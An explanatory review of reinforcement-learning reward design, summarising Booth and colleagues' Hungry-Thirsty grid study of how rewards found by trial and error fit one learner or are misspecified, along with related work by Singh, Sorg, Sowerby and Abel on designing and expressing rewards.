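A reward that works for one learner often fails for another. Two learners can train on the same reward, with the same optimal policy, and one may get close to that policy while the other hardly improves. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a small grid in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They also surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Thirteen had changed a reward because the agent's performance had levelled off too low, and seven had changed one to close a loophole. These practitioners changed rewards to fix poor learning at least as often as to fix a wrong optimum.

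### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with some walls between them, and each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. True performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, or "fed". The best policy is to eat until thirsty, go to the water, drink, and return to the food.

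Each reward function in the study is a list of four numbers, which are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true measure is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Raising the second number above the first encourages the agent to drink, but raising it too far gives the agent a reason to stay at the water.

Booth and colleagues gave each number in the reward one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that plainly favour drinking over eating, which left 5,196. For each reward they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes with ε = 0.15. They compared discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. They scored each agent by its number of fed steps out of the 400,000 in training.

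The comparison between algorithms covered Q-learning and three methods that use neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN (a version of Double Q-learning). Because neural networks take much longer to train, the comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the user study described below. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

### How much the rankings changed

Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by score in each setting, then compared the rankings for each pair of settings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

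| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

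Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.07 means that the two settings rank about 53.5% of reward pairs in the same order, when chance alone would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each score averages only ten runs. Ranking the rewards twice in the same setting would show how much, but Booth and colleagues report no such check. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real but much smaller than it first appeared.

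The largest differences between Q-learning settings held up in 1,000 further runs. The table shows three of them, with approximate averages.

| Reward | Fed steps in one setting | Fed steps in another |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 94,000 at γ = 0.8 | 13,000 at γ = 0.99 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,000 at γ = 0.99 | 10,000 at γ = 0.5 |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 78,000 at α = 0.05 | 28,000 at α = 0.25 |

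The first two rewards fail for different reasons. Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the agent receives −1 at every step unless it is both fed and not thirsty, so the intended policy is optimal at either discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent probably fails because it learns too slowly. If the table's entries start near zero, they start far above the value of receiving −1 for ever, which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −5 at γ = 0.8. With α = 0.05, an entry needs about 1,400 updates to lose half of this excess at γ = 0.99, but only about 70 at γ = 0.8. On a 6 × 6 grid, 400,000 steps allow fewer than 1,000 updates per entry, so at γ = 0.99 the agent may still be trying out actions when training ends.

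The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] penalizes the agent slightly more for being only hungry than for being both hungry and thirsty. At γ = 0.99, the reward for eating outweighs this difference. At γ = 0.5, a thirsty agent at the water, five steps from the food, gets a return of −0.1 if it never drinks and about −0.18 if it drinks and sets off to eat. The optimal policy is to stay thirsty, so the reward is misspecified at that discount factor. The low correlations therefore reflect both exploration failures and changes in the optimal policy, and τ does not separate them.

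### The best reward in each setting

The top-scoring reward differed between every pair of Q-learning settings. To check whether this was due to chance, Booth and colleagues compared each setting's top reward with the top three from another setting, running each 1,000 times. The setting's own top reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Both exceptions involve the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which won at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8 it averaged about 107,000 fed steps, compared with 88,000 for the supposed winner. At γ = 0.5 it averaged about 101,000, compared with 99,000. The highest of 5,196 noisy averages is likely to be partly due to luck, for the same reason that the highest entry in a Q-table tends to be too high.

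The reward that transferred well between learners equals 0.55 times the true reward, minus 0.05 on every step. Because every episode has the same length, the subtraction lowers all policies' returns equally and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the reward did not suit every learner. With α = 0.25, it averaged only 54,000 fed steps, while the reward [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] averaged 77,000.

Among the 107 rewards compared across algorithms, the true measure came first for PPO and A2C, but other rewards came first for DDQN and Q-learning. Booth and colleagues did not test Sarsa, so the study does not show how well rewards carry over between Sarsa and Q-learning.

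### Thirty practitioners and one grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The software plotted the true measure as the agent trained. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their final choice ranked in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the rest used a 4 × 4 grid.

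Booth and colleagues tested each final reward by computing its optimal policy with value iteration, using the participant's own γ. They then checked whether that policy did as well on the true measure as the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, were misspecified, although participants knew that their reward had to work for any placement of food and water.

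One of the rewards that failed was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.5 per step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that follows the intended policy averages about 0.62 per step if food and water are 3 steps apart, but only 0.39 if they are 9 steps apart, because it spends more time walking while thirsty. The reward therefore works on the 3-step layout but keeps the agent at the water on the 9-step one.

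Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each condition was. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], makes it optimal to drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up rewards over time. Knox and Stone had found a similar habit among non-experts who trained an agent by pressing keys.

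Nearly all participants (97%) added hints to the true measure, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards. To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted the final reward as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants included in this test, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. The test excluded eight others who had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even on the easy layout.

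This test favors the hypothesis, because an earlier reward has to beat the final one with only one of the three algorithms, and by only 2% of the million training steps. Averaging scores over the three algorithms lowers the count to 11 of 24 (46%). Neither test checks whether the final reward did better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of these participants may have just picked a worse reward. The study gives stronger evidence that people misstate the task than that they fit rewards to a particular learner.

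### Why trial and error fits the learner

A designer who tests several rewards sees how well one learner performs with each after a limited number of steps. That score depends on both the reward's optimal policy and how quickly the learner approaches it. The best-scoring reward may therefore make up for a weakness of that learner, such as poor initial values in its table, and lose its advantage with a learner that lacks the weakness.

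The effect of the 0.05 penalty in [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] depends on the learner's discount factor, γ. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward affects exploration in the same way as raising every starting entry in the table by 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.99, 0.25 at γ = 0.8 and 0.1 at γ = 0.5. A designer who adjusted the penalty until the agent explored the right amount at γ = 0.99 would get much less exploration from the same reward at γ = 0.5.

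Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to one learner if some other reward gives worse results with that learner but better results on average over a wider range of learners. The definition uses only the true measure to compare results, so a reward can be overfitted even if its optimal policy is exactly right.

Overfitting can also bias comparisons between algorithms. If a designer adjusts a reward until Q-learning does well and then trains Sarsa on it, a worse result for Sarsa may reflect the choice of reward. Booth and colleagues recommend specifying two rewards, one to define the task and one as a setting of the learner. An experimenter could then tune the second reward for each algorithm and score the algorithms on the first.

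### Fitting the reward on purpose

A reward can also be deliberately fitted to a learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the Hungry-Thirsty grid in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, where they searched for the reward that makes a given agent do best on the designer's measure within its lifetime. Their agent used ε-greedy Q-learning with γ = 0.99 on a 6 × 6 grid, for one continuous lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tested 3,240 rewards and averaged the results for each over random placements of food and water. For each reward, they used the best α and ε from a coarse set, so that no reward could win just because the learning rate suited it.

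The true measure, which rewards being fed and gives 0 otherwise, did very poorly, another example of the sparse-reward problem. Singh and colleagues suggest that it can't benefit from optimistic starting values because it has no negative rewards. Rewards with a penalty for hunger did better, and the best, [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], also penalises thirst.

Every reward that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst gave a hungry agent an extra penalty for being thirsty. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and was quite sensitive to its size. With some larger penalties, the agent spent less of its life thirsty but ate less. The penalty is not potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and the search had to find a size that helped without trapping the agent at the water.

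If such rewards work by compensating for a limitation, they should stop helping when the limitation is removed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with agents that learn a model of a small grid and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The grid has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The alternative rewards add a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently in its current cell.

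The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths. At some depths, it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of 8, which let the agent see the worm from anywhere, no other reward could improve on the true reward.

In a second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but saw the worm only when standing on it. With the true reward, it ate about once in 116,000 steps, far less often than an agent moving at random, which ate once in 167. With the best designed reward, it ate once in 13 steps, and an agent that could remember where it had looked ate once in 9. These agents were planners, so the results support the explanation but don't measure its effect on Q-learning or Sarsa.

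### Designing rewards for fast tabular learning

A less risky approach is to choose a target policy first, then look for the reward under which an agent learns it fastest. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) did this for tabular Q-learning in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They call a reward correct if its optimal policy is the target policy. They drew about 10 million random rewards for a textbook 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a lava cell and unreliable moves, and found 5,000 correct ones. Q-learning learned the target policy at very different speeds under these rewards.

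Sowerby and colleagues propose two measures of a good reward. The action gap is how much more the best action is worth than the second best. The subjective discount is the lowest value to which γ could be reduced with the target policy staying optimal the whole way down, though the learner keeps its original γ. A low subjective discount means that the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead.

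For a fixed policy, returns are sums of rewards with known weights, so requiring the target action to be better by at least δ in every state puts linear constraints on the rewards. A linear program can then find the rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize δ, both at the learner's γ and at a chosen lower one. On the 4 × 3 grid, this method gave rewards of −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava, compared with the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. Averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 steps, the action with the highest table entry matched the target policy 88,364 times with the designed rewards and 83,666 times with the usual ones.

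A second test used a line of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. Consistent with Koenig and Simmons's analysis, Q-learning learned faster with a penalty of −1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal. The action gap was 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward. The larger gap can't fully explain the faster learning, because multiplying the goal reward by 20 would raise its gap to about the same level without changing the choices of a learner that starts from a table of zeros. All the learner's entries would be 20 times larger, so their order would stay the same. The penalty helps because the initial zeros are optimistic when every step is penalized.

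Extra rewards along the route did not always help. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state. When all subgoals gave −0.7 and other states −1, Q-learning learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, it learned much faster. They also tested reward functions with a separate value for every state. One worked well and another, with an action gap near zero, worked badly, even though both had the correct optimal policy.

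Booth and colleagues object that these results come mostly from one Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings, so the fast rewards may be fast only for that learner. Sowerby and colleagues mention preliminary results with R-MAX that agree with their main results, but the objection still applies to other learning rates and to Sarsa. Even if a reward designed with Sowerby and colleagues' method is slow for another learner, it still has the right optimal policy at the γ it was designed for.

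A designer can also keep adjusting the reward as the learner changes. In a simple case from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the learner considers only immediate rewards and starts by choosing actions at random. In each round, the designer gives the worst remaining action the lowest possible reward, and the learner stops choosing it. The designer must already know which actions are bad.

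### Tasks that no reward can express

For some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action works for any learner, because no such reward can express what the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, no matter which. Under a reward of this kind, if "always left" and "always up" are both optimal from every cell, then left and up are both optimal actions in every cell. A policy that goes left in some cells and up in others is therefore also optimal, though the designer wanted to exclude it.

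Adding the first move to the state solves this particular problem. The reward can then be 1 for repeating that move and 0 for any other, but the table becomes larger. Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed and prove that a linear program can either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In their example, rewards depend only on the state, and the two actions have opposite effects in the two environments. The desired policy therefore keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second. In contrast, the failures in the Hungry-Thirsty study were avoidable, since the true measure works as a reward for every placement of food and water.

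Abel and colleagues tested Q-learning on a task that a reward can express. They used the 4 × 3 grid, with a fire cell in place of the lava and moves that slipped sideways 35% of the time, and accepted only two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies never choose a move that could slip into it. They used the linear program to design a reward for this task and compared it with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They trained Q-learning for 250 episodes of 10 steps, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and averaged 50 runs. Q-learning quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward. The usual reward makes other policies optimal, so Q-learning came close but settled on slightly different behaviour.
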